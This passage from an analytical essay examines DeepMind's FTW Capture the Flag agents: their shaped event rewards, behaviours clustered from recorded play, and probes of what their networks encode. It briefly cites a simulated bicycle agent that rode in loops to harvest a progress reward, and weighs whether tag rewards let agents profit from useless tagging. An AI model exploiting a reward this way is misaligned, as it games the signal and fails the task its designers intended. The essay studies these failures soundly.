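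This fits a more general framework, which Zheng, Oh and Singh build on in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*. In that framework, the best internal reward is the one that leads the agent to do best on the actual task. It doesn't have to resemble the task, and it can depend on the learner's weaknesses. An agent that looked further ahead, for example, might win most often with a smaller reward for tags.

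In the football project, PBT adjusted the discount factor as well as the rewards, and in one version each kind of reward had its own discount factor. A similar arrangement in Capture the Flag could let a capture influence an agent's choices much further in advance than a tag. The FTW agents had a fixed discount factor of 0.99, so selection could compensate for the discounting of later rewards mainly through the reward amounts in the table.

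Designers who set rewards by hand have used tags in a similar way. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test environments for groups of learning agents, includes a paintball version of Capture the Flag in which both teams also paint territory. Agents that act at random rarely capture the flag, so the documentation suggests extra rewards to speed up learning. Alongside a standard team reward of 25, an agent gets 5 for picking up the opposing flag, 3 for returning its own and 1 for zapping an opponent, with 1 more if the opponent has the flag. The rewards for both kinds of zap match those for tagging in Quake III. Nothing indicates that the designers valued zapping for itself.

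### When extra rewards are safe

A reward that helps an agent learn can also teach it the wrong thing. In a well-known example, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle received a reward for progress towards its destination. It learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward again on every lap.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid this. They start with a potential, Φ, which assigns a number to every state of the environment. It can be any number, though in practice one would choose higher numbers for more promising states. *Inverse RL*, a set of lecture notes, writes out the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ as

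F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward by moving to a state with a higher potential and loses it by moving back. Adding up the extra rewards over a game gives

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, as does every later term. If the potential is zero when the game ends, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent can't influence the starting state, so the extra rewards add the same total to every policy and don't change which policy is best.

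*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the rewards other than adding rewards that come from a potential or multiplying all rewards by a positive constant can make a worse policy look best. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of reward shaping to extra rewards that do not come from a potential.

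A potential-based reward for tagging is easy to construct. Let Φ be 1 while an opponent is waiting to respawn and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent receives 0.99 at the moment of the tag, loses 0.01 at every step while the opponent is away, and loses 1 when the opponent comes back. After discounting, these add up to zero. The agent gets an immediate signal that the tag was promising, but the tag increases its total discounted reward only if it leads to something good, such as a capture.

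The FTW agents' table, by contrast, has no event for an opponent respawning, so an agent keeps the reward for a tag when the opponent returns and gets it again for tagging the same player. An agent that waits near the opposing spawn point could in principle repeat this all game, like the bicycle on its loop. The table comes closer to cancelling the reward for picking up the flag, since an agent that then loses the flag to a tag receives a penalty. But the reward and the penalty change independently, so nothing keeps them equal.

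Event rewards like these are therefore not guaranteed to preserve the best policies, but this doesn't prove that they made the agents play worse. The 1999 result concerns changes that are safe in every environment, and other changes may be safe in a particular game. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by describing the full set of changes that preserve the best policies.

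The theorem also fits the FTW agents imperfectly. It covers rewards added to an original reward, but the agents' internal reward replaced the reward for winning. It deals with a single decision-maker in an environment whose dynamics stay fixed, whereas in Capture the Flag three other players are learning at the same time and each agent sees only part of the map.

A guarantee that the internal reward preserved the best policy might not even have been desirable. Suppose the original reward were for captures alone, with the discount factor of 0.99. The best policy for that reward neglects anything half a minute away, and a potential-based reward for tags would preserve that policy. The agent might learn faster, but it would learn to be just as short-sighted. A reward that makes up for the discount has to change which policy is best, so it can't be potential-based. A tagging reward that can change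 the best policy can help the team, but it can also let an agent gain from tags that don't.

PBT was the only safeguard, and it works only against tagging that makes an agent lose games. It does little about useless tagging, such as tagging when the result is no longer in doubt, because an agent that does this still wins just as often.

The direct way to find out what a reward contributes is to change it and train again. Kliem and Dasgupta (2023) took a similar approach with event rewards at the US Naval Research Laboratory, in *Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play*. Their agents learned a simulated one-on-one marine version of Capture the Flag, in which grabbing the flag, capturing it and tagging the opponent are all rare. Well-chosen rewards for these events improved the agents' play, shortened training and let the researchers gauge how much each sub-task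 mattered for winning. The researchers could also design rewards to give an agent an aim besides winning, such as saving energy.

For the FTW agents, the equivalent experiment would set the reward for tagging players without a flag to zero and let PBT adjust the other 12 rewards. PBT only multiplies the rewards, so one that starts at zero stays at zero. If the new agents tagged far less but won as often, the reward would have caused much of the original tagging without benefiting the team. If they tagged nearly as much, flags and self-protection would be enough to explain the tagging. The preprint's comparisons can't distinguish these two cases because they replace all 13 rewards at once.

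## Following, camping and defending: behaviours recorded in play

Agents with similar reward tables may still play quite differently. To find out what the FTW agents did in their games, Jaderberg and colleagues recorded thousands of matches and used a program to sort short stretches of play into groups. Three of these groups are relevant to how the agents treated opponents: waiting in the opponents' base, following a teammate and defending the home base. Each became more or less common during training, which offers some evidence about its purpose.

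### Sorting play into 32 groups

Each agent played 1,000 games alongside a copy of itself against two of Quake III's scripted players, set to Bot 3, the middle of five skill levels. The researchers cut the games into two-second clips of 30 steps, so a five-minute game gives 150 clips per player. At every step, 56 yes-or-no features from the game engine describe the player's situation.

| What the features record | Number of features |
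|---|---|
| Whether each of the other three players is near | 3 |
| Whether each base and each flag is near | 4 |
| Captures, drops, pick-ups and returns by the agent, its teammate or an opponent | 12 |
| Tags the agent makes or receives, with or without a respawn | 4 |
| The kind of room the agent is in | 4 |
| Which other players the agent can see | 5 |
| Which other players are in the same room | 5 |
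| Whether the agent can see each base | 4 |
| Where each flag is, who holds it and whether the agent can see it | 13 |
| Whether the agent is waiting to respawn | 2 |

A clip is therefore a grid of 1,680 ones and zeros. Comparing two grids entry by entry would work badly, because the same manoeuvre half a second later fills different entries. The researchers first compressed the clips with a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder reads a clip, x, and produces a code, z, of 128 numbers. The decoder tries to rebuild the clip from the code. In its standard form, training maximises

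E[log p(x | z)] − D(q(z | x) ‖ N(0, I))

The first term is higher when the decoder rebuilds the clip accurately. The second term, where D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises the encoder when its codes, q, stray far from a standard bell curve, N(0, I). Clips with similar content tend to end up with similar codes.

The researchers then took the codes of 400,000 clips and fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the codes as coming from several overlapping clouds:

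p(z) = π₁N(z; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π₃₂N(z; μ₃₂, Σ₃₂)

Each cloud k has a centre μₖ, a spread Σₖ and a share πₖ of all the clips. A clip belongs to the cloud most likely to have produced its code. The researchers set the number of clouds at 32, so the model would have returned 32 groups however many distinct habits the agents had.

The program sorts each clip into one of 32 numbered groups, and people supplied the names. Among the groups, Jaderberg's team recognised camping in either base, defending, following teammates, respawning and moving through empty rooms. The preprint calls these behaviours "automatically discovered", which is accurate for the grouping but not for labels such as "defence" that already imply a purpose. The supplement reports no check of whether several people, shown the same clips separately, would have chosen the same names.

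The method is probably better at detecting where agents spend their time than how they fight. An agent that stands in a room for a whole clip switches on that room's feature 30 times, whereas a tag is brief, so a decoder that ignored tags would lose little accuracy. The features also omit missed shots, so an agent that fired at every opponent in sight would leave no direct trace unless it hit one. The preprint does not list chasing opponents who have no flag among its named behaviours, but a method like this could easily have split such chases across several groups.

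### Comparing two players' profiles

Counting how often each group occurs gives a player's behavioural profile, a list of 32 shares that add up to one. The researchers compared profiles with the Hellinger distance. For two profiles p and q it is

H(p, q) = √( ½ · Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

The distance is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for players who have no behaviour in common. Because of the square roots, a behaviour that only one of the players shows adds a lot to the distance. Suppose player A attacks half the time and defends half the time. Player B attacks 46 per cent of the time, defends 50 per cent and camps for the remaining 4 per cent. Player C attacks 54 per cent of the time and defends 46 per cent. B and C each differ from A in 4 per cent of their play, but B's distance from A is about 0.14 and C's is only about 0.03.

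A profile also omits the order of events, which matters a lot for camping. An agent that waits in a base and then takes the flag can have the same profile as one that takes the flag first and waits afterwards.

### Opponent base camping

A camping agent waits in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear. The flag returns when the agent's teammate completes a capture, or when an opponent touches it after a carrier has dropped it. After a capture, the camper can pick the flag up immediately and start another run.

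The benefit can be large. Suppose the trip between the bases takes 20 seconds and no opponent interferes. Two players who run out and back together capture the flag every 40 seconds, or seven times in a five-minute game. If one of them waits at the opposing base while the other carries the first flag home, they can then take turns, with one carrying the flag home while the other runs back for the next. After the first capture they score every 20 seconds, for a total of 14.

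The New York Times' *DeepMind Can Now Beat Us at Multiplayer Games, Too* (2019) describes a related habit, in which agents raced towards the opposing base when a teammate was about to score. An agent that arrives slightly early has to wait, so clips of it would look like camping. Either way, the tactic depends on a teammate carrying the flag back to their own base, as Max Jaderberg pointed out to the newspaper.

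Camping appeared early in training, when the agents also had a large internal reward for picking up the flag. That reward may have encouraged camping, since a waiting agent gets no reward until the flag returns. With the discount factor of 0.99, a pick-up ten seconds away has only about 22 per cent of its full value, so the reward has to be fairly large to keep an agent in place.

Among the trained agents, Jaderberg and colleagues observed camping only in those with the temporal hierarchy. The hierarchy is meant to help an agent stick to a course of action, but this doesn't fully explain camping, because a wait can last much longer than the interval between the slow network's updates. These agents probably also had the external memory, and remembering that the flag will return to the room seems at least as useful for camping as having a network that updates slowly.

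On the available evidence, opponent base camping is best classified as aimed at the flag rather than at the opponents. The relay between two teammates would work just as well in an empty base, and the timing also makes sense for capturing flags.

An agent waiting in the opponents' base for the flag is also standing where tagged opponents respawn, so it can tag them again as they appear. This may also help the team, since an opponent who can't leave the room can't attack or chase the flag carrier. When both flags are away, the opponent holding the agent's flag has to bring it to this room, so a tag there can allow the teammate waiting at home with the other flag to score.

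But an agent that prefers tagging would also be drawn to the same room, because it offers a steady supply of opponents. If the flag reappears while an opponent is in view, a flag-seeking agent should take it and go, perhaps firing on the way out, while an agent there for the opponents would often leave it. The recorded features include flag pick-ups, tags and the presence of opponents in the room, so the data needed for this comparison existed, but the published profiles don't separate the two cases.

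### Following a teammate

In the features for following, the agent is near its teammate, can see them and often shares a room with them. The text of the preprint describes the behaviour more narrowly, as following a teammate who has the flag. The follower can then tag pursuers and, if an opponent tags the carrier, pick up the dropped flag and continue towards home.

Press accounts give other purposes for following teammates. The New York Times mentions agents following teammates as they raided the opposing base, before anyone had a flag to protect. According to MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind's AI has used teamwork to beat humans at a first-person shooter*, agents followed teammates to outnumber opponents at key moments. All of these purposes are plausible, and a clip of one agent running behind another could fit any of them. A beginner might also follow its partner because the partner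 seems better at finding the way.

Following a teammate became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. In every version of the behaviour, the follower moves with its teammate rather than pursuing opponents, who matter when they threaten the carrier or stand between the pair and a flag. Following therefore counts as objective-directed. This is least certain when agents follow to outnumber opponents, because two agents with an advantage in fights could use it whether or not the fight mattered to the objective.

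The disappearance of following during training is weaker evidence that the behaviour was objective-directed than it may seem. An objective-directed agent would stop following when it no longer helped, but learning over 250,000 games can also remove a habit from the network altogether. We can therefore infer little from it about what a particular agent at the midpoint of training would have done if following had suddenly become useless.

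### Did following fade because teamwork improved?

In DeepMind's public account, Jaderberg and colleagues write that the agents followed teammates less as they learned to cooperate "in a more complementary manner", meaning that they began to divide the work. The relay described above shows why this would help. A follower who runs home with the carrier is in the wrong place for the next flag, whereas a camper or a defender is already where the team needs somebody.

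*From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021), from another DeepMind project, reports a similar sequence, with division of labour measured directly. It fell at first because both teammates chased the ball and got in each other's way, then began to rise after about 1.5 billion steps, and play became more coordinated. So learning agents can move from crowding together to splitting up. But crowding around a ball is clumsier than escorting a flag carrier, and the football result doesn't establish that the FTW agents changed for the same reason.

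The evidence from Capture the Flag that teammates divided the work is indirect. Defence became more common as following declined, as one would expect if teammates were taking different jobs. But a behaviour profile describes each player separately, so it can't show whether two teammates' roles were complementary. For example, two agents that each spend half their time attacking and half defending could alternate, so that one always defends while the other attacks. They could also attack together and then defend together, or choose roles independently and end up in different ones half the time. The individual profiles would be identical in all three cases, although the agents would be dividing the work only in the first.

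The missing measurement is how often one player attacks while its teammate defends, compared with how often this would happen if they ignored each other. If the first player attacks for a share a of the time and its teammate defends for a share d, the expected rate is about a × d. A clearly higher rate would indicate complementary roles, provided that the state of the game didn't push both players into them anyway. The researchers recorded games with two copies of the same agent, so they could have tracked this rate over training.

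Several other changes could have reduced following without any improvement in teamwork:

- The agents became better at surviving. A carrier who can outrun or tag its pursuers doesn't need an escort.
- The agents became better at finding their way. An agent that knows how to reach both bases has less use for a guide.
- Their rewards changed. The growing penalty for opposing captures would pull each agent towards its own base, even if it paid no attention to where its teammate was.
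- A successful family of agents happened not to follow, and copies of them replaced the agents that did.
- The agents kept following from further back. The distance features record only whether a teammate is within a threshold, so a looser formation might land in a different group.

The choice of opponents makes the first of these more likely. Bot 3 stayed the same while the agents improved, so the measured games became easier, and by the end an FTW team won nearly all its games against Bot 3. An agent might stop escorting the flag carrier against such opponents but still do so against other FTW agents, which are far more dangerous to a carrier, and the published curve wouldn't show this.

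DeepMind's explanation may well be part of the answer, but better individual play against a fixed opponent would also produce this decline. The published profiles give no reason to prefer either explanation.

### Home base defence

A defending agent stays in or near its own base to protect the flag. Jaderberg and colleagues report that this behaviour "resurges" towards the end of training, and they connect its return with the agents' larger internal penalty for captures by the other team.

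The connection is reasonable, but two curves rising late in the same training run are weak evidence that one caused the other. The influence could also run the other way. Once agents could defend, a larger penalty for conceding would have made them defend more and win more, so selection would have favoured the larger penalty. Both effects could also have occurred, one after the other.

Defending involves opponents more directly than camping or following does, because its purpose is to make them fail. Preventing an opposing capture usually helps a team as much as making one of its own, so an agent whose only goal is to win has good reason to defend. The home base is also a sensible place to tag, because an attacker tagged beside the agent's flag has to come back from the far side of the map, whereas an opponent tagged in their own base loses very little ground.

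An agent with an aversion to opponents scoring would also defend, and the internal penalty for opposing captures could have produced such an aversion. Knowing whether defence decreased once the team had a safe lead would help tell the motives apart. An agent that still passed up easy captures to stop one that couldn't change the result would seem more concerned with stopping its opponents. None of the 56 features records the score or the time remaining, so the profiles can't be used to check this.

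If the trained agents almost always beat Bot 3, much of their defending in those games was unnecessary for winning. That would fit either a motive to stop opponents for its own sake or a habit learned against stronger players. Some of the defending may also be why the agents won so reliably. Home base defence therefore does not settle whether the agents had such a motive, and protecting the flag in order to win is enough to explain everything reported.

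### The closest match to human play

The researchers computed the same kind of profile for human players and found that it was most similar to that of the FTW agent after 200,000 games, less than halfway through training. According to a chart in Jaderberg and colleagues' public account, the agents reached the level of average human players at around 100,000 games and that of strong players at around 180,000. The agents therefore behaved most like humans shortly after they reached the level of the strong players.

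This could simply mean that players of similar strength face similar situations. A weak player spends more time waiting to respawn or looking for the flag, and a strong one spends more time carrying it, so a player's profile partly reflects skill. The agents then kept improving for another 250,000 games while their behaviour became less like that of the humans, so these later gains didn't come from playing more like humans.

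The "most similar" profile is only the closest of those compared, and it may still differ a fair amount. The human sample was also much smaller. Forty people each played two games against Bot 3 and seven in mixed teams, which gives at most 360 player-games, compared with 2,000 for each agent (1,000 games with two copies). If the human profile included the mixed games, some of the difference could come from different opponents or partners.

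Even a perfect match with human play would not reveal why the agents acted as they did. One person may camp in the opponents' base to get the next flag and another to annoy the opponents, but both would produce the same features. Jaderberg and colleagues call camping and following "human-like behaviours", which is a fair description of the agents' movements but doesn't extend to motives.

Quake III's scripted bots have a setting called "vengefulness", which someone set to 0.1 at the lowest skill level, 0.5 for Bot 3 and 1.0 at the two highest levels. They also have settings for aggression and self-preservation. The FTW agents have no such settings, so anything comparable would have to be inferred from how they play.

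### What later methods add

Later methods for finding behaviours address some of these gaps. The most relevant for teamwork comes from Google Research. *Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) cites the Capture the Flag analysis as earlier work and introduces a method that learns two levels of code from recorded play. One code describes what the whole group is doing, and each agent also has its own code, which the method tries to predict from the group's.

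A method for identifying joint behaviour was tested in a game where two agents move between regions A and B. Both receive a reward unless they are both in B. Across 50 training runs, each agent learned to go to A in some runs and to B in others. Looking at the agents separately would suggest four combinations, but the method found three groups of joint behaviour, matching the three combinations that earn a reward. Applied to FTW teammates, this kind of analysis could show whether "one defends while the other attacks" was a distinct joint pattern or two separate habits that sometimes coincided.

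The two-level method also predicted individual actions better than a variational autoencoder with a single group code. In the game with two regions, its prediction error was 2.4, compared with 5.0 for the autoencoder. The two methods found about equally compact groups, so the benefit came from connecting the group's behaviour to each member's.

Omidshafiei and colleagues also checked their groups against labels from OpenAI's researchers. They mixed 400 recorded games of hide-and-seek from four stages of an OpenAI project. OpenAI's researchers had labelled these stages with descriptions such as "fort building" and "ramp defense". The groups corresponded well to the labels, although the method had not received them. The FTW analysis lacked this useful check, but each label covers a whole stage of training and gives little information about single moments.

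In that test, the seekers' behaviour looked alike in the fort-building and ramp-defence stages, perhaps because the hiders had shut them out in both. The group a player's behaviour falls into can therefore depend on what its opponents are doing, which is a reason for caution when inferring motives from groups. Likewise, an FTW agent's share of "home base defence" may partly reflect how often its opponents attack.

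Groups can also change with the data. The reproducibility study *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024) repeated an earlier analysis and recovered its main behaviours in a simple grid world. It also found an additional behaviour with 60 recordings, which disappeared with 250. In more complicated environments, some groups differed from those in the original work. It would be helpful to know whether camping, following and defence would still appear with 20 or 50 groups instead of 32, or in a second run of the same procedure.

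A fixed two-second clip may begin in one behaviour and end in another. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that can assign a new group at any action. For a camping agent, this would help researchers find when it stops waiting and check whether a flag or an opponent had just appeared.

Other recent work still relies on people to decide what counts as a tactic. *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) defined four behaviours in advance and counted how often trained teams used them. Defenders spread out to cover several threats in 92.6 per cent of games and concentrated on a target in 81.4 per cent, while agents acting at random hardly did either. The paper concludes that the trained agents act "deliberately". The comparison shows that training produced the behaviour, but a difference from random agents is not enough to establish intention.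 *DRG-MAPPO* (2026), on simulated air combat, makes a stronger claim with less evidence. Based on a single illustrated two-against-two engagement, it describes one aircraft as deliberately drawing enemy fire so that its partner can attack from the side.

Learning more about a behaviour's purpose requires looking at sequences of behaviour or changing what the agent knows. *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (2022) describes groups of behaviour with formulas in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time. One formula might be "stay in the opposing base until the flag appears, then take it", and another "stay in the opposing base until an opponent appears, then tag them". Testing both against the recordings would distinguish agents that camp to take the flag from those that camp to tag opponents. According to the paper, however, grouping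 by similarity finds frequent patterns, which are not necessarily the sequences that lead to a goal.

In *Expandable Decision-Making States for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning in Soccer Tactical Analysis*, Ide, Someya and colleagues (2025) build models of football players from match data. They relate the models' choices and predicted future reward to ideas such as marking pressure and open passing lanes. A comparable analysis of an FTW agent could test whether its predicted reward rises when an opponent without a flag comes into range, and how large that rise is compared with the rise for a flag.

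Interventions give the strongest evidence of what a behaviour depends on. The football project mentioned above measured how much an agent's choice of action changed when the researchers altered one element of the scene. After about five hours of training, the ball had 40 times as much influence as the teammate and 700 times as much as either opponent. The other players gained influence later. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes a test for agents whose networks contain explicit estimates of facts about the other players. The researchers replace an agent's estimates about its teammate with a neutral value and measure the team's reward. If the reward falls, the agent was using those estimates to coordinate.

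The FTW agents had no such explicit estimates, so the test would need adapting. One version would hide the teammate from an agent's view during a clip of following or camping, and another would hide an opponent who had no flag and posed no threat. If hiding that opponent changed the agent's route but not its chance of winning, the agent would have been responding to the opponent for some reason other than winning.

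## What the agents' networks encoded about teammates and opponents

An agent needs some record of where opponents are and what they are doing to ignore one who doesn't matter or go out of its way to tag one. Jaderberg and colleagues searched the FTW agents' recurrent networks for such information. They found plenty about flags, bases and other players, and most of their reported findings about opponents concern whether one has the flag. It is harder to tell whether the agents used this information when choosing their actions, though researchers have since tested whether other game-playing agents do so.

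### Linear probes

At every step, the state of an FTW agent's two recurrent networks is a long list of numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to answer one yes-or-no question about the game from this list alone. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the agent's internal state, w is the set of weights and b is a constant. The researchers fit w and b to recorded games, using correct answers from the game engine, and leave the agent's network unchanged. A probe this simple could hardly recognise a flag carrier in an image, so if it is accurate, the network has probably already done most of the processing needed to identify one.

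Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 questions, such as whether the agent is carrying the flag, whether its teammate was recently in view and whether it is about to enter the opponents' base. They asked each question at five time offsets, from 20 frames earlier to 20 frames later, for a total of 200 features. If a frame is one of the 15 images the agent receives each second, the offsets cover only about 1.3 seconds either way. A probe that can predict where an agent will be in 1.3 seconds may be detecting the direction it is running in rather than a plan.

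The researchers used 4.5 million game situations, as many as one player meets in 1,000 full games. They scored each probe only on games that were not used to fit it. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a probe scored on the same games could do well by memorising.

The score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. It is the chance that the probe gives a higher probability of yes to a random moment when the right answer is yes than to a random moment when it is no. Guessing scores 50 per cent and a perfect probe scores 100. Plain accuracy would be misleading for rare situations. If both flags were lying loose on the map in 2 per cent of moments, a probe that always predicted no would be right 98 per cent of the time, but its AUC would be only 50 per cent.

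That situation, "both flags are stray", is the preprint's example. The probe put the two moments in the right order 91 per cent of the time for the FTW agent and 70 per cent of the time for the self-play baseline. The researchers also found that the FTW agent encoded facts about the past particularly well, as one might expect from a network with a slow component and an external memory.

The baseline is the self-play agent with default points. It differs from the FTW agent in its training partners, reward and network, any of which could explain the gap. The FTW agent's probe also reads from two recurrent networks, while the baseline's reads from one, so the FTW probe may do better simply because it has more inputs. The researchers also tested an untrained FTW agent, which is a useful check because even a random network preserves some information from the image.

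### What the agents learned first

Jaderberg and colleagues repeated the study on versions of the FTW agent from different points in training. The agent's network first encoded facts about its own base, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag. Facts about tagging and the teammate's situation became readable later.

This order would make sense for an agent that learns about flags first and about other players once they start to affect its results. Similarly, the ball influenced the actions of DeepMind's football agents long before the other players did.

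Some facts are easier to see than others. The indoor bases are painted in team colours, whereas another player may cover only a few pixels of an 84 by 84 image. Agents early in training also hit opponents less often, so they have fewer tags to learn from. Some of the questions are about the near future, which is hard to predict for an agent that still acts more or less at random.

The late appearance of tagging therefore doesn't show that it was unimportant to the agents. The relative reward for tagging an opponent also grew over training. Because the network trains partly by predicting its own rewards, a larger reward for tags could have led it to encode them better.

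### Neurons for flag carriers

A probe can use the agent's whole internal state. The researchers also looked for single neurons, each one number in that state, whose value alone would let them answer a yes-or-no question. They recorded 100 games against Bot 3 and used a program to find the neuron and cut-off value that best separated yes from no. They called the neuron distinctly selective if this rule was right at more than 97 per cent of the 450,000 steps.

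The FTW agent had four highly selective neurons and the self-play agent with default points had two. One of the FTW neurons was active only when the agent's teammate held the opposing flag. Another encoded whether an opponent held the agent's own flag. In their public account, Jaderberg and colleagues also show a neuron that encodes whether the agent is respawning.

The 97 per cent rule uses plain accuracy, so a neuron that carries no information about a fact could still pass if the fact is true in fewer than 3 per cent of moments. This is probably less of a problem for the flag neurons, because players carry flags for a good part of most games. The preprint also plots how the neurons' activity differs between situations.

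After 45,000 games, the agents' networks encoded whether the teammate had the flag, but the information was spread across many neurons. The single neuron encoding it appeared at around 200,000 games. The trained agents still had it at the end, when they had mostly stopped following their teammates, which is one behaviour the information could have supported. An agent that camps or defends also benefits from knowing that its teammate is bringing a flag home.

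The neuron that indicates an opponent has the flag is the closest thing in the preprint to a representation of an opponent's goal, since a flag carrier is partway to a capture. But it also indicates the status of the agent's own flag, which only an opponent can carry. An agent needs this information as much to get its flag back as to make the carrier fail.

### Clusters of internal states

Jaderberg and colleagues mapped the agent's internal states using t-SNE, a method that arranges complicated data on a flat map so that similar items end up close together. Each point is the agent's internal state at one moment, coloured by the situation in the game. Points of the same colour clustered according to flag status, the kind of room the agent was in and whether it was respawning. The self-play agent's map was less orderly, especially for flag status.

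The public account also lists the teammates and opponents in view as part of the situation, but the preprint doesn't name visible opponents among the things that organised the map. Flags may affect the agent's internal state more than a passing opponent does. The difference could also come from how long each situation lasts, since a flag can be away from its base for many seconds, while an opponent may cross the screen in one second. If a recurrent network's state changes gradually, longer situations are more likely to form a visible cluster.

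The researchers coloured the same map by the internal reward the agent later received and by the reward it predicted. The preprint doesn't report whether the predicted reward rose when an opponent without a flag came into range.

### What the agent was looking at

A saliency map estimates which parts of an image affect a particular number in the network. For the pixel in row i and column j, it measures

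sᵢⱼ = ‖∂f / ∂xᵢⱼ‖₁

which is how strongly f responds to a tiny change in that pixel. The number f can be a neuron's activity, for example, or the agent's value function, its estimate of how much internal reward is still to come.

One example in the preprint tracks the neuron for an opponent holding the flag over a few steps of a game. The neuron is most sensitive to the opponent carrying the flag at first, and two steps later it is sensitive to both opponents. Another two steps later, the carrier has returned to base after being tagged, the flag is home, and the neuron's sensitivity has shifted to the on-screen status information.

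This neuron therefore seems to respond to opponents only while they are relevant to the flag. However, any neuron that encodes flag possession should behave this way, and other neurons may have continued to track the opponents. The evidence also comes from a single situation that the researchers selected. The screen shows the status of the flags, so the neuron's activity may partly reflect that indicator.

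The value function was sensitive to flags, other players and the on-screen information, though the exact objects depended on the context. This result could be more relevant to motives, because the value function includes the reward the agent expects from tags. But the saliency measure doesn't show whether an object raises or lowers the predicted reward. An opponent who comes into view could raise it because the agent is likely to tag them, or lower it because they are likely to tag the agent.

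### What the agent recalled

Jaderberg and colleagues also studied what the FTW agent kept track of by recording where it was when it wrote each entry in its external memory and how often it later read that entry. They compared these reads with random reads from places the agent had visited earlier in the game.

On a new map, the agent at first recalled its own path. Once it found the entrances to the two bases, it mostly recalled memories from those entrances. Across 1,000 maps, fully trained agents recalled memories from near their own base and just outside the opponents' base more often than chance would predict.

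The researchers presume that these memories helped the agents find their way, which is plausible because every map is new and every capture requires a trip between the bases. But players also run into each other at entrances, so the same memories could contain information about opponents, and an analysis of locations can't separate that from information about the route.

### Questions the probes did not ask

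Opponents appear in these results largely in connection with the flag, partly because of what the researchers chose to look for. They wrote the 40 questions and took the answers from the game engine, which tracks where everyone is and who has the flag. Some questions concerned tagging, the nearest thing to harm in this game. But none tested whether the agent represented a tag as bad for the opponent, and the game engine couldn't have supplied that answer.

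The researchers could have asked whether tagging a particular opponent at a particular moment would improve the team's chance of winning, and estimated the answer by replaying the game many times from that moment, with and without the tag. If the agent's network had no information about whether a tag would help, the agent would have trouble limiting itself to useful tags, whatever its motives were. Probing the network for the score and the time remaining would help show whether an agent that tags opponents in a decided game could have known that the game was decided.

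### Why readable information may go unused

A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but the agent may not act on it. The probes read the full state of the recurrent networks, whereas the agent computes its next action from z, the set of numbers that links the fast and slow networks. Information about an opponent could therefore be readable in the full state without affecting z or the agent's actions. The network is also trained on pixel control, and it may encode such information because tracking moving players helps with that task.

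A failed probe is also hard to interpret. The network may lack the information, or it may store it in a form too complicated for a linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum of the network's activations.

Single neurons can seem more important than they are. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games* compares the teammate neuron to concept cells, which are brain cells that respond to a particular person or thing. According to *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), neuroscience has historically focused on neurons with clearly selective responses, partly because of technical limits on recording neural activity.

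A few months before the FTW preprint, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether such neurons matter more than others. Two of the four authors, Ari Morcos and Neil Rabinowitz, also worked on the FTW agents. They studied networks that classify images and measured how strongly each neuron preferred one class:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

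where μ_max is the neuron's average activity for its preferred class and μ_rest is its average activity for all the others. They then set each neuron to zero and measured how much worse the network performed.

A neuron's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much damage removing it did. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, close to zero. In one that classified small colour photographs, it was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers.

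Morcos and colleagues conclude that methods based on highly selective neurons may be misleading. They note that they tested selectivity only for image classes, so their result may not apply to a neuron selective for "teammate has the flag". Later findings conflict. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) mentions research in which removing neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing others. It also warns that removing one neuron can give misleading results if other neurons carry the same information.

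The FTW agent's network had spread information about the teammate across many neurons before a single neuron encoding it appeared. If those other traces remained, silencing that neuron could easily have little effect, even if the agent relied heavily on the information. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) notes another limit: removing a neuron after training tests only a network that learned with that neuron in place. A network trained without it might have managed just as well.

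### Changing what the network encodes

A better test is to change the information inside the network and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They first trained linear probes to predict what would happen at each square, such as whether the agent would step onto it later and, if so, from which direction it would first arrive.

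They then built levels with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the agent took the short route. To change this, the researchers added the probe's weights for "never" to the part of the agent's internal state that represented the short route:

h′ = h + w_never

They also added the weights for the direction leading onto the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made edits of similar size with the weights of untrained, random probes.

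| Route changed | Weights added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | Trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent's own | Random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's | Trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box's | Random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The trained probes had clearly found information that the agent used to choose its route. The control with random edits is important because those edits often succeeded about 30 per cent of the time. Bush and colleagues also trained probes directly on the agent's observations to see how much the network had added. The same comparison would show how much the FTW agent knows about the flags beyond what the on-screen indicators show. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes reading a Sokoban agent's plans directly from its network, without probes.

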